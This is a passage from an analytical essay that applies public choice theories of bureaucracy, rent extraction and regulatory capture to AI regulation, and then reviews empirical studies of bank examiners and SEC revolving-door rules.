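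| Agency wants the largest budget; take-it-or-leave-it offer | 40 | $2.4m | $2.4m | 0 | 0 |
| Agency wants the largest discretionary budget; take-it-or-leave-it offer | 20 | $1.6m | $1.2m | 0 | $0.4m |
| Agency wants the largest budget; flat price per inspection | 20 | $1.2m | $1.2m | $0.4m | 0 |
| Contractor without competitors; flat price per inspection | 10 | $0.8m | $0.6m | $0.1m | $0.2m |

Comparisons of real public and private producers also suggest that ownership may matter less than competition. Dollery and Hamburger report that a 1977 survey found public producers less efficient in most of the activities it covered. Another economist reviewed the same studies in 1982 and attributed the difference to whether the producers faced competition.

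### Tests of the models

In *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, Thomas McGuire (1981) tested Niskanen's model against other researchers' estimates of the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. An agency that wants the largest possible budget will not expand beyond the point where more output brings in less money. The elasticity of demand for its services should therefore be at least one. Conybeare reports that three of these earlier studies gave 19 elasticities, of which only six were above one. McGuire also derived a prediction about how agencies' demand for labour responds to its cost, and existing research did not support that either.

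Most of these studies dealt with local governments, and McGuire suggested that local politicians know more about their agencies than national ones do. His results are therefore weaker evidence about a national AI agency that works in secret. But higher elasticities would not have proved the model right, because in the example with inspections at $60,000, the elasticity is 1.5 both for Niskanen's agency and for a legislature that buys the efficient amount.

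Niskanen ran his own test in 1975, using changes in agencies' appropriations over time. He found that some merged agencies received more money than they would have separately, and inferred that larger agencies had more bargaining power. But a government may merge agencies because it already plans to do more in their field.

In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the stated spending preferences of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers in the US government. The executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 per cent of the public wanted to spend more, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the executives (Government Executive, 2002). Health department officials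 also favoured less spending than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, all responsibilities of their own department.

Dolan acknowledged that people often ask for more spending without thinking about the cost, and that executives know more about current budgets. Comparing executives with the public may therefore make them look more frugal than they are. She also measured opinions, and an official who tells a researcher that spending is too high may still ask for more money at the next budget meeting. The results still count against the idea that senior officials simply want bigger programmes, and they fit Dunleavy's point that much programme money does little for the people who administer it.

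Tests of Dunleavy's own theory have had mixed results. Dollery and Hamburger compared the agencies in Australia's federal budget in 1982–83 with those in 1991–92. Niskanen's theory predicts that most agencies would grow, while Dunleavy's predicts that governments would split off small policy units and that agencies with a high ratio of core to programme budget would grow most. Average staff in 72 mid-sized agencies that survived the decade rose by 17 per cent, but total staff fell from 248,138 to 230,030. Only 15 of the 67 new agencies clearly fitted Dunleavy's pattern, and the budget ratio did not predict growth. Staff in regulatory and tax agencies grew by about half, which may just reflect the priorities of the centre-left government that held power throughout.

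*Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) draws on interviews with 77 serving and retired British officials. From 1988, the British government had moved much routine work into separate executive agencies, as bureau-shaping officials would have wanted. But the interviewees said politicians had driven the change. More than 80 per cent thought the heads of departments had become more involved in management, and none thought the heads' policy role had grown. Officials may describe their own motives too favourably, but they have less reason to misreport how their jobs changed.

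Weimer judges the record of Niskanen's model to be mixed, citing a 1991 collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion that is the usual summary of the first two decades of tests. He adds that the model is hard to test because its predictions depend on how legislators oversee an agency. Niskanen (1996) later called his original theory clearly incomplete. These tests do not justify presuming that any new AI agency will expand as far as it can. Politicians can also shrink an agency whatever its officials want, as recent cuts to US cybersecurity staff show.

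### Threats that bring in money

In Stigler's theory, industries pay politicians for favours. The law professor Fred McChesney argued that they also pay to avoid harm. This is rent extraction, in which officials obtain payments or favours by threatening to impose a cost or withhold a permission. According to a review of his book on the Independent Institute's website, McChesney thought earlier theorists had portrayed politicians too passively, as mere brokers between interest groups.

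McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined*, gives the example of a proposed tax of $1 on every six-pack of beer. If the tax would cost brewers $300 million in profits, they would be better off paying any smaller sum to stop it. The tax revenue would go to the Treasury, but the brewers' contributions would go to the legislators' own campaigns, so legislators may gain more by proposing the tax and then dropping it. A researcher who studied only enacted laws would miss this transaction.

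*The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, a review by Sidak (1998), describes how McChesney tested the idea on President Clinton's plan to control drug prices. McChesney followed drug companies' share prices after Clinton's election. The companies lost value and did not recover it when Democrats shelved the plan in September 1994 or when Republicans won Congress two months later. McChesney inferred that the companies had paid to have the threat withdrawn. But investors may have expected another government to try again, and nobody can tell from share prices who paid whom. McChesney conceded that he had no compelling evidence that extraction was more common than the sale of favours.

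Sidak asked why companies would not refuse to pay and go to court. Local telephone companies had recently gone to court and persuaded an appeals court to strike down federal pricing rules that they considered confiscatory. The Supreme Court overturned much of that ruling in 1999, but a company that may win in court should still be willing to pay less to avoid a threat. Going to court might be less useful to an AI developer, because if a rival will release a better model within months, a delay can destroy much of a new model's value before a judge hears the case.

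McChesney thought politicians would target wealth that its owners cannot easily move, and would find little to take from new industries. Sidak replied that success in a new industry attracts politicians, citing Microsoft as an example. Frontier AI companies are young, but they depend on very large data centres, which they cannot quickly move abroad. Payments tied to chip export licences are one place to look for rent extraction in AI, though a payment to the Treasury differs from one to a politician.

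### Fear of blame

An official who approves a product that later kills people may lose her job. If she delays a useful product, the people it would have helped may never know. This difference gives her a reason to be more cautious than the public would want.

As in De Chiara and Schwarz's theory, let q be the probability that a product does damage D, but let G now be its gain to society as a whole. The public wants approval whenever q is below G/D. Suppose the official loses r points of reputation for a delay and s points if a product she approved does harm. She will approve only if q is below r/s.

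If the gain from a model is $100 million and the damage from a disaster is $1 billion, the public would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. An official who loses one point for a delay and 100 for a disaster will accept a risk of only 1 per cent. She will block a model with a 5 per cent risk, even though its expected benefit is twice its expected harm.

If the damage would be $10 billion, the public's limit also falls to 1 per cent, so the official is exactly as cautious as she should be, although she is only protecting her career. At $100 billion, the public's limit is 0.1 per cent and she is not cautious enough, because the most she can lose is her job, however many people a disaster harms. Fear of blame therefore causes too much delay for products that can do modest harm, and too little for those that could cause a catastrophe.

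Officials can also shift blame to someone else. A senior Home Office official told Marsh and colleagues that Kenneth Baker, then Home Secretary, had favoured making the prison service a separate agency because this would distance him from an organisation that could ruin his career. An AI regulator might similarly require companies to hire outside auditors. This could improve safety if the auditors knew more than the regulator, but it would also give the regulator someone to blame.

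### A regulator and a state laboratory

Budget maximization predicts that an AI regulator will ask for more staff and wider powers. Regulators can also make companies bear much of the cost of their rules, so a legislature that watches only the agency's budget will underestimate the total cost of regulation. Extra inspections might still be worthwhile if the legislature has also underestimated the dangers of AI. But a regulator that wants money must please the people who provide it. The Center for Public Integrity describes how the US Federal Communications Commission backed away from a rule on free air time for political candidates after members of Congress threatened its budget. AI companies could weaken a safety rule by getting friends in the legislature to make the same threat.

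Bureau-shaping would draw the regulator's senior staff towards strategy papers and international negotiations, and away from the repetitive work of testing models. Officials engaged in rent extraction would prefer vague rules to clear ones, since a company that can prove it has complied has no reason to pay. They would also enforce the rules unreliably, because a threat brings in money only if officials are willing to drop it.

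Fear of blame would make the regulator slow to approve new models, as long as nobody punishes delay. Someone is more likely to punish delay with AI than with a medicine whose potential patients do not know what they are missing, because an AI company knows what each month of delay costs and can complain to legislators. And harm that appears years later, or in another country, may never damage the career of the official who approved the model.

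A state laboratory that trained its own models would have different temptations. Its legislature might pay for capability, which it can see, but be unable to check how much the laboratory spends on safety. In Niskanen's example, Q would now measure capability, and $10,000 of the $60,000 cost of each unit would pay for safety work. If the laboratory does this work, it can deliver 40 units and obtain a budget of $2.4 million. If it secretly skips the work, each unit costs $50,000, and it can deliver 50 units and obtain $2.5 million. A director who wanted the largest budget would therefore build the more capable but less safe system.

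Fear of blame might not restrain an official who runs a state AI laboratory. She could lose her job for falling behind a rival country as well as for an accident, and secrecy might hide only the accident. Rent extraction is less of a concern inside the laboratory, which has no power to license anyone, but the ministers who control it could demand favours from companies that want its contracts. If bureau-shaping dominated, senior officials would keep the prestigious research and contract out the rest, perhaps including the safety tests.

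A budget-maximizing director's preference for scale over caution depends on what the legislature pays for and can check. If legislators funded safety work separately and had independent experts verify it, the director would have a reason to do more of it, perhaps more than was worth the cost.

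## How the theory has been applied to AI regulation

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to regulate his own industry. He recommended an agency that would license AI systems and could take the licence away from a company that broke safety standards. Some writers who apply public choice theory to AI expect large AI companies to seek demanding rules that keep competitors out, while others expect them to seek weak rules or none.

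### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle had explained requests like Altman's forty years earlier. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he observed that people often want the protection regulation can give them. Some airline executives, for example, missed the days of uniform fares. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints his statement that industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change, and losses that threaten profits and jobs.

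Yandle's title refers to laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competitors for the day. Yandle thinks a regulation is especially durable if it has both kinds of supporter. Stigler had described what politicians receive in return for a favour, and in Yandle's account the Baptists also give politicians a reason they can state in public.

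In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (Reason, 2024), Yandle cast Altman as both Baptist and bootlegger. Altman had signed a statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is a Baptist's argument. But OpenAI could also gain from helping to set standards that every later company would have to meet. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon endorsed licensing too, and compared it to a driving test. Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic and asked, "who can know?" That is fair to Altman, but the testimony could not have counted against the theory, because the theory allows for both sincere and selfish supporters.

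Yandle worried most about regulation by continual meetings. In a regulatory "sandbox", companies try out new products together with officials and advisers. He feared that the companies would learn what their competitors were developing, lose some of their reason to invent, and settle into something like a cartel. He wrote that fixed rules have problems too, but at least they don't oblige competitors to cooperate.

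The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Its argument allows that they may be sincere. Lawmakers know little about a new technology, so advocates who meet them repeatedly can influence which problems they take seriously. Industry lobbyists then work on the details of the resulting laws. According to R Street, these laws are much the same as if the industry had lobbied for them openly, but a public outcry is less likely.

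R Street thinks some companies get involved early because they expect harsher rules if they stay away, but it gives more weight to competition. The lead in generative AI has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Companies under that much pressure have a motive to seek protection from competition, though falling prices suggest they have not yet won much of it.

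Some proposals that R Street criticises fit its theory badly. One would let the government seize the assets of companies it believes are developing superintelligent AI, and another would pause data centre construction. The largest developers would lose most from both, so as bootleggers they ought to oppose them. Safety advocates and incumbents are natural allies only when a rule costs the incumbents less than it costs their rivals.

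### What a rule costs large and small companies

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one with sales of $50 million, which would probably have to close or sell itself. The shares differ because the cost is fixed. If compliance cost each company 0.1 per cent of its sales, the small one would pay only $50,000.

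Advocates of the theory tend to overlook that the large company has to pay as well. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, winning all of the small company's customers would bring it $10 million a year, half of what the rule costs it. It would gain only if the rule drove out more than two such rivals, or one that would have grown much larger.

A size threshold changes the result. If the rule applies only to companies with sales of at least $500 million, the small company pays nothing, and the large one still pays $20 million, but the rule no longer removes its rival. The rule instead discourages growth among companies near the threshold. At the same profit rate, a company just below it earns about $100 million and would need sales of $600 million to earn as much after paying for compliance, so it may decide to stay below the threshold. The public also bears a risk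 if a company below the threshold can build a model as dangerous as any larger company's.

Some laws apply their threshold to the model instead of the company. Ball points out that a fixed threshold will cover more models as the technology improves, including those of small companies that cannot afford to comply. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. A model that costs $100 million to train this year would then cost $10 million next year, which a company with sales of $50 million might be able to afford. Thresholds can also miss models that matter. Many thresholds written before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training at the end, would not have covered them. Ball would rather regulate the company as a whole, though he recognises that this raises the problem of capture again.

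### The case against a single regulator

Thomas Metcalf's paper *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that AI safety rules have "enormous potential" for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the paper's three conditions for capture, which include information asymmetry. A summary on Longterm Wiki also mentions the high stakes and surveys in which 62 to 79 per cent of people support regulating AI. But most voters cannot tell a good safety law from a poor one, so politicians may be able to satisfy them with either.

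Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition fits a company that wants a barrier against rivals better than one that only wants to avoid regulation. The conditions for capture fit both cases. For example, a company that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate the need for an expensive precaution or hide a danger.

Ball also argues that when risks are hard to measure, regulators find it difficult not to defer to companies that understand them better, and that this can happen through ordinary contact, without corruption. But he doubts that AI companies will use their influence to keep out competitors. He writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers to entry in recent decades. He says the large ones have more often turned existing rules to their advantage, citing the legal scholar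 Lina Khan's account of how Amazon grew by finding ways around antitrust law.

Ball is more concerned about everyone else who would lobby the regulator. AI threatens the business of schools and universities, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies, which together have great political influence. A single regulator with authority over all frontier AI would give them what he calls a "chokepoint", one office where any of them could try to slow AI down or make it less useful. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to review every contract an AI drafts. Yandle's 1983 list included this kind of protection from technological change. Ball accepts that these groups may argue for their interests, but he wants elected legislators to decide such conflicts openly and fears that legislators would instead leave them to a supposedly technical agency.

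Ball's own example slightly weakens his argument. He takes the idea of compulsory review by licensed professionals from a bill in the Nevada legislature, so professions can evidently pursue it without a central AI regulator. Olson's reasoning also implies that small, well-organised groups have an advantage in legislatures. And a regulator with power only over catastrophic risks could not require a lawyer to check a contract. Ball's argument is therefore much stronger against a regulator with the broad mandate he has in mind than against one with a narrow mandate.

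Ball also objects to the government's monopoly on regulating. He argues that Americans distrust monopolies in most things, yet nearly everyone assumes that only the government can regulate. He would let private regulators compete under government oversight. But AI companies would choose their own regulators, and the people their models might harm would have no say, so the most lenient regulator could win the most business. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

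Ball departs from Niskanen on funding. He expects Congress to give an AI regulator too little money, and cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, but Ball reports that the office lacked the funds to enforce them properly and used outdated computer systems. An AI regulator in that position would depend even more on the companies for information. He is less pessimistic about staff, because the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable experts despite the obstacles of government employment.

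### When capture means weak rules

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the opposite worry to Yandle's. They feared that industry influence would leave AI with weak regulation or none. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identify the claim that regulation stifles innovation as one of the industry's most common arguments.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how safety work could help companies avoid binding law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks designed to get around copyright. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it, and treated lobbying as the main way to change it. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also change the law.

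Their clearest example is the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities. Several companies have promised stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability level, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support those promises. But when governments propose binding rules, companies call the same science immature. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, by writing that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should help develop the tests. The companies also fund outside researchers who work on the tests, which can make voluntary commitments look more independent than they are.

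The companies' two positions are compatible, because a test may be good enough for a company that can revise it next month and still be too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge show that safety work can serve to hold off regulation, but they do not claim that the tests fail to protect people. They offer less evidence that companies intended to hold off regulation, and Carpenter and Moss would require evidence of that intent before calling it capture.

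They also report that Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, from its AI Act. The final law exempts free and open-source systems, except for high-risk and certain other uses. The exemption fits the weak-rules version well, but it is hard to explain as a barrier to entry because it also helps many small developers.

The technology industry's opposition to SB 1047 does not settle whether large AI companies want weak rules or rules that keep out competitors. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how large parts of the industry still fought it "with all their might." A company that wants weak rules would oppose such a bill, but a company that wants to keep out competitors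 might too, because a law that covers only the largest developers adds to their costs without removing small rivals.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided and, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s to test it. He suggested that the kind of politics to expect from a policy depends on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread across many. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* sets out the four combinations, which appear here with hypothetical AI examples.

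| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread across many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: lawyers and AI companies fight over compulsory human review | Entrepreneurial politics: a safety rule that only the largest developers pay for |
| **Costs spread across many** | Client politics: a licence that keeps out newcomers and raises prices | Majoritarian politics: safety research paid for by taxpayers |

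Stigler's theory fits client politics. A safety rule for frontier models looks more like entrepreneurial politics, in which the companies have strong reasons to resist the rule and no single member of the public gains enough to fight for it. Such a law usually needs a politician or campaigner who can make the public care about it.

The same rule can belong in different cells of Wilson's typology for different companies. Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classified changes in policy, so the relevant cost is the one a rule adds. A law that requires safety tests adds little cost for a developer that already runs them and a lot for one that does not. The first developer may therefore see the law as a benefit, while the second opposes it.

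Companies can also weaken a law and still benefit from the barrier to entry it creates. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how California legislators hurried to pass a consumer privacy act in 2018 after a wealthy property developer threatened to put a stricter measure to the voters. Industry groups lobbied for favourable definitions and softer provisions instead of trying to block the bill, and the cost of compliance still fell hardest on small companies. The act also gave users real new rights, so even on this account the capture was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

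### What each version predicts

The policies that large AI companies ask for should help to decide between these versions, especially when legislators offer to exempt small companies. The table includes sincere concern about safety because it can also explain why a company would ask for regulation.

| Explanation | What large AI companies should ask for | If small companies are exempt |
|---|---|---|
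| They want barriers (Yandle, R Street) | Licences and other fixed costs for everyone, or bans on rivals | They lose interest or turn against the rule |
| They want weak rules (Yew and Judge) | Voluntary standards, delay and exemptions | They still oppose a strict rule |
| Other groups want protection from AI (Ball) | A regulator with narrow powers, or none, while threatened professions ask for human review | Little changes |
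| They are sincerely worried about safety | Enforceable rules that bind themselves | They still support the rule, unless the exempt companies are dangerous |

OpenAI alone has behaved in ways that fit several rows of the table. Altman's 2023 call for licensing could reflect a desire for barriers to entry or sincere concern. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a forum post, notes that in Europe the company lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which carries strict legal requirements. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that it called state-controlled. A ban would remove a rival, although OpenAI presented it as a security measure.

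A company may find it easier to welcome an agency that nobody has designed yet than to accept a specific duty that will soon apply to it. The amendments it seeks to actual bills are therefore better evidence of what it wants than its speeches. Even support for a bill can mislead, because a company that wants weak rules may back a mild national law to escape stricter state ones.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, reports that AI companies and lawmakers support creating an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision and can put a broker out of business by expelling it. Frazier warns that if AI companies needed a certificate from a similar body to release a model, its decisions could determine which companies may compete. Companies that wanted to keep out competitors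 would ask for compulsory certification and a large say in the standards newcomers must meet, while those that wanted weak rules would try to keep membership voluntary and limit federal supervision.

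## Statistical studies of financial regulators

Few companies build frontier models, and officials have made few decisions about them that researchers could count and compare. Economists who want to measure whether regulators favour an industry often study finance instead. The United States has thousands of banks in roughly the same business, and examiners visit them on a schedule and grade them all on one scale. Researchers can also trace which government lawyers brought each case.

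A simple comparison of strict and lenient regulators would be misleading, because American banks can choose who supervises them. If banks under a lenient regulator fail more often, the regulator may have let them take too many risks, or risky banks may have chosen it because it was lenient. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after one of its previous regulators began looking harder at its property appraisals.

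### One bank, two examiners

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, got around this problem by using the Riegle Act of 1994, which Congress passed partly to cut red tape for banks. Under the act, state and federal examiners alternate at state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. A bank cannot arrange for the milder examiner to come in a bad year. Over thousands of visits, both kinds of examiner should therefore find banks in equally good condition, and a consistent difference in their grades must come from the examiners.

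Examiners sum up each visit in a CAMELS rating (capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk) from 1, the best, to 5. A worse rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and stop it from getting permission to merge or open branches. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination are in the rotation, so the study mostly measures how examiners react when a healthy-looking bank first shows signs of trouble.

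In an earlier version with detailed results, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) counted rating changes between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent. Among downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69 per cent. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The difference was largest in the grade for management, which probably leaves the most room for judgment.

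Under federal examiners, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks adjusted their books in advance because they expected stricter examiners. If so, the true difference between the examiners is larger than the measured one.

### Why state examiners were softer

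Officials may apply identical rules differently for reasons other than capture. Agarwal and colleagues considered three explanations. State examiners might want to protect local jobs and lending ("control"), might lack the money or skill to spot problems ("confusion"), or might be serving the banks, perhaps in the hope of a job ("corruption").

To choose between these, they looked at where and when the gap between state and federal ratings was widest. When local unemployment rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the gap widened by about half. It was narrower in states that spent more on training examiners or had more experienced ones. A state's record of convicting officials for corruption made no difference.

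Agarwal and colleagues tested the "revolving door" argument that examiners go easy on banks in order to be hired. They used examiners' online CVs to estimate what share of them in each state had moved to jobs in finance. If the argument were right, states with higher shares should have been more lenient, but they were stricter. This is weaker evidence against the revolving door than it seems, because Agarwal and colleagues also used the share to measure examiners' skill, on the reasoning that finance companies hire capable people. Examiners in a state with many departures may have been both more skilled and more tempted to be lenient. The result suggests that the temptation did not outweigh the skill, but it could still have existed.

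In the January 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) were more open to capture as an explanation, suggesting that states might be lenient for the sake of fees. State supervisors charge each bank in proportion to its size, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, do not charge for examinations. A state therefore loses income when a large bank moves to another regulator, and state examiners were especially lenient with large banks. The researchers called their evidence on the causes "far from conclusive". A year later they found the same pattern but pointed out that large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the pattern fits all three explanations.

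| Version | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades | Explanation for state leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Federal Reserve 76%, FDIC 65% | Federal Reserve 43%, FDIC 58% | Partly capture through fees, partly the quality of staff |
| April 2013 | Federal Reserve 73%, FDIC 60% | Federal Reserve 35%, FDIC 46% | Concern for the local economy, then lack of resources; no support for corruption or revolving doors |
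| Published 2014 | Federal examiners downgrade "almost twice as frequently" | State examiners upgrade more often | Local economic conditions and, "to some extent", resources; no support for self-interest |

The published conclusion about self-interest may go too far. A state official who is lenient with banks in a recession might want to spare families from unemployment, or might answer to a governor worried about the next election. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It studies a reform from around the start of the twentieth century that put previously independent bank regulators under state governors. After the reform, fewer of the banks under a governor's authority failed during campaigns for governor. Failures did not fall during campaigns for other offices, or among nationally chartered banks. If governors were delaying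 closures to win votes, this is closer to self-interest among officials than to capture by the banking industry.

### The state supervisors' reply

In a March 2012 letter, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials in question, complained that the 2012 version contained not "a single piece of evidence" of capture (CSBS 2012). It also argued that state and federal examiners consult each other constantly and often visit banks together, so nobody can attribute a rating to one of them. But consultation should bring the ratings closer together, which makes a persistent gap harder to explain. The results also held when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger FDIC banks, where joint visits were normal.

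Another objection was that the FDIC gave more upgrades as well as more downgrades, and that it shared supervision of the banks behind 86 per cent of the observations. This was a fair reading of the 2012 figures, in which the FDIC's share of upgrades was 58 per cent. In the 2013 version its share was 46 per cent, which makes the objection much weaker, although such a large change between drafts is a reason for some caution about the figure.

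CSBS was defending its own members, but it was right that a harsher rating is not always a better one. Examiners have to use judgment, and a local official may know that a bank is sounder than it looks to federal examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. But a severe recession could cause both the leniency and the failures, and their results show that state examiners became more lenient as unemployment rose. They also found that banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners were more likely to become "problem banks" later. But a problem bank is one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so this test partly compares examiners' opinions with one another.

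### What strict supervision does to a failing bank

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), written for a 2026 Columbia University conference on bank regulation, uses the same rotation to study what strict supervision achieves. It compares banks by whether a federal or a state examiner was due to examine them early in the 2008 financial crisis. At the end of 2007, the two groups had nearly identical ratings, similar sizes and similar shares of bad loans.

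Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, which is large when only 3.4 per cent of the banks failed. Banks that failed closed about 430 days sooner under strict supervision and cost the deposit insurance fund about 9 cents less per dollar of assets, against an average of 22 cents. But strict supervision also reduced loan growth over the crisis by about 6 percentage points and led banks to cut branches and staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no such effect on lending in their longer period, so strict supervision may reduce lending mainly in a crisis.

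The figures for speed and cost come from only 116 failures, and the saving to the insurance fund is weakly significant. Strict supervisors may have saved money by stopping bad banks before they lost more, or they may have closed some banks that were in better shape to begin with. Correia and colleagues do not say whether strictness was better for society overall.

Their results do suggest that state examiners have an incentive, apart from any favours, to spare weak banks. Local borrowers keep their loans, while much of the cost of a later failure falls on an insurance fund that banks across the country pay for. A government that hosts a large AI developer could be in a similar position if it gained the taxes and jobs while most of the people the developer's models might harm lived elsewhere.

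Examiners may also look lenient because they recognise dangers late, even if no bank has influenced them. Correia and colleagues found that examiners' ratings predict a bank's failure very well a year ahead, but that four or five years ahead the ratings do worse than measures from the bank's own accounts, especially how fast its lending is growing.

### Leniency or toughness as a way to get hired

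Agarwal and colleagues could only compare whole states. Other researchers have studied individual officials, and they disagree about how job prospects outside government affect officials' behavior. Under the capture explanation, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Under the skill-building explanation, which economists call the schooling hypothesis, officials are tougher, because tough and competent work teaches them skills employers will pay for and builds their reputation. Posner made a similar point about ambitious junior staff.

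Suppose a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, could bring a difficult fraud case against a bank. Winning would add $30,000 a year to what law firms would pay her, but would end her chance of a job at the bank, which is worth $10,000 a year to her. She has a financial reason to bring the case. If no law firm is hiring, she has a financial reason to drop it. An official who tests AI models may be closer to the second situation, because only a few developers might want her skills. However, one of them might pay well for someone who had been hard on its rivals.

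The two explanations predict opposite effects from a rule that makes private jobs less attractive. Officials who were lenient to please future employers should become stricter, while officials who were strict to impress them should become more lenient.

### The SEC's 2014 restriction

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a rule of this kind. American law forbids senior federal officials to contact their former agency on a client's behalf for one year after they leave, although they can still give advice behind the scenes. Officials count as senior if their base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. The SEC obtained exemptions in 2003, arguing that the restriction made it hard to recruit people from industry. The exemptions covered supervisory accountants, attorneys, economists and other "middle managers", according to *SEC Finally Finalizes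 Revolving Door Rule*, by the watchdog group POGO. The SEC's inspector general criticised the exemptions in 2011, and they ended in April 2014.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied data from 2010 to 2017 on 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose salaries were within $5,000 of the threshold. Before the change, lawyers just above and just below the threshold were about equally active. Once the restriction covered those above it, they became more active than those below, as the capture explanation predicts, filing more cases that alleged fraud and more that the defendant contested instead of settling.

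But the lawyers could partly control which side of the threshold they were on. The share just below it rose from 64 per cent before the reform to 94 per cent afterwards, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues themselves argue that officials pass up promotions and raises to stay under it. Those who stayed above it may have been the people who cared least about leaving and most about enforcement. If so, the reform may have sorted the lawyers into two groups without making anyone stricter. These shares also mean that fewer than 70 of the 1,502 yearly observations came from lawyers above the threshold after the reform, so the result depends on a small group.

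Salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 of the 166 federal agencies in the study, including the FDIC. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that about half of the staff at these agencies would accept lower pay to keep their future job options open, and that the typical sacrifice was $6,400 a year. Employees paid just under the threshold were also more likely to leave government and become lobbyists.

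These 33 agencies imposed about 15 per cent fewer paperwork rules than the others, and their average rule took less time to follow. Kalmenovitz and colleagues see this as further evidence of leniency, but the evidence is much weaker than the SEC result. The other agencies include the Social Security Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, which do very different work from a financial regulator and may need more forms.

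A longer ban might achieve little, because officials can avoid it by staying under the threshold. In an article for ProMarket, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao use a mathematical model to estimate that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent. They estimate that doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would halve leniency, but would also reduce the number of people willing to work for the government by 4.1 per cent. That could be a serious loss for an AI regulator that already struggled to hire experts.

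### Evidence that revolving-door officials are stricter

Other studies support the skill-building explanation. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) reports that deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later moved to the private sector had enforced the rules more aggressively. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) describes what appears to be an early version of that study and attributes the extra effort to the lawyers' job prospects. Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense.

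Kalmenovitz and colleagues object that researchers usually learn which officials were heading for industry only after those officials have left. Private employers may hire the lawyers who were already the best and toughest, in which case the prospect of a job changed nobody's behaviour. The same objection applies to studies that find leniency. Duchin and Wang cite one study which found that insurance commissioners who later joined the private sector had been more lenient, and another with a similar result for patent examiners. Companies may have hired these officials because they already sympathised with business.

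Duchin and Wang avoided part of this problem by studying the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, whether or not they ever worked in business. About 69 per cent had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64 per cent moved there afterwards. Agencies brought 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year under heads with private-sector experience, and the total penalties were almost six times as large. These heads also issued more rules that added regulation, but not more rules that removed it.

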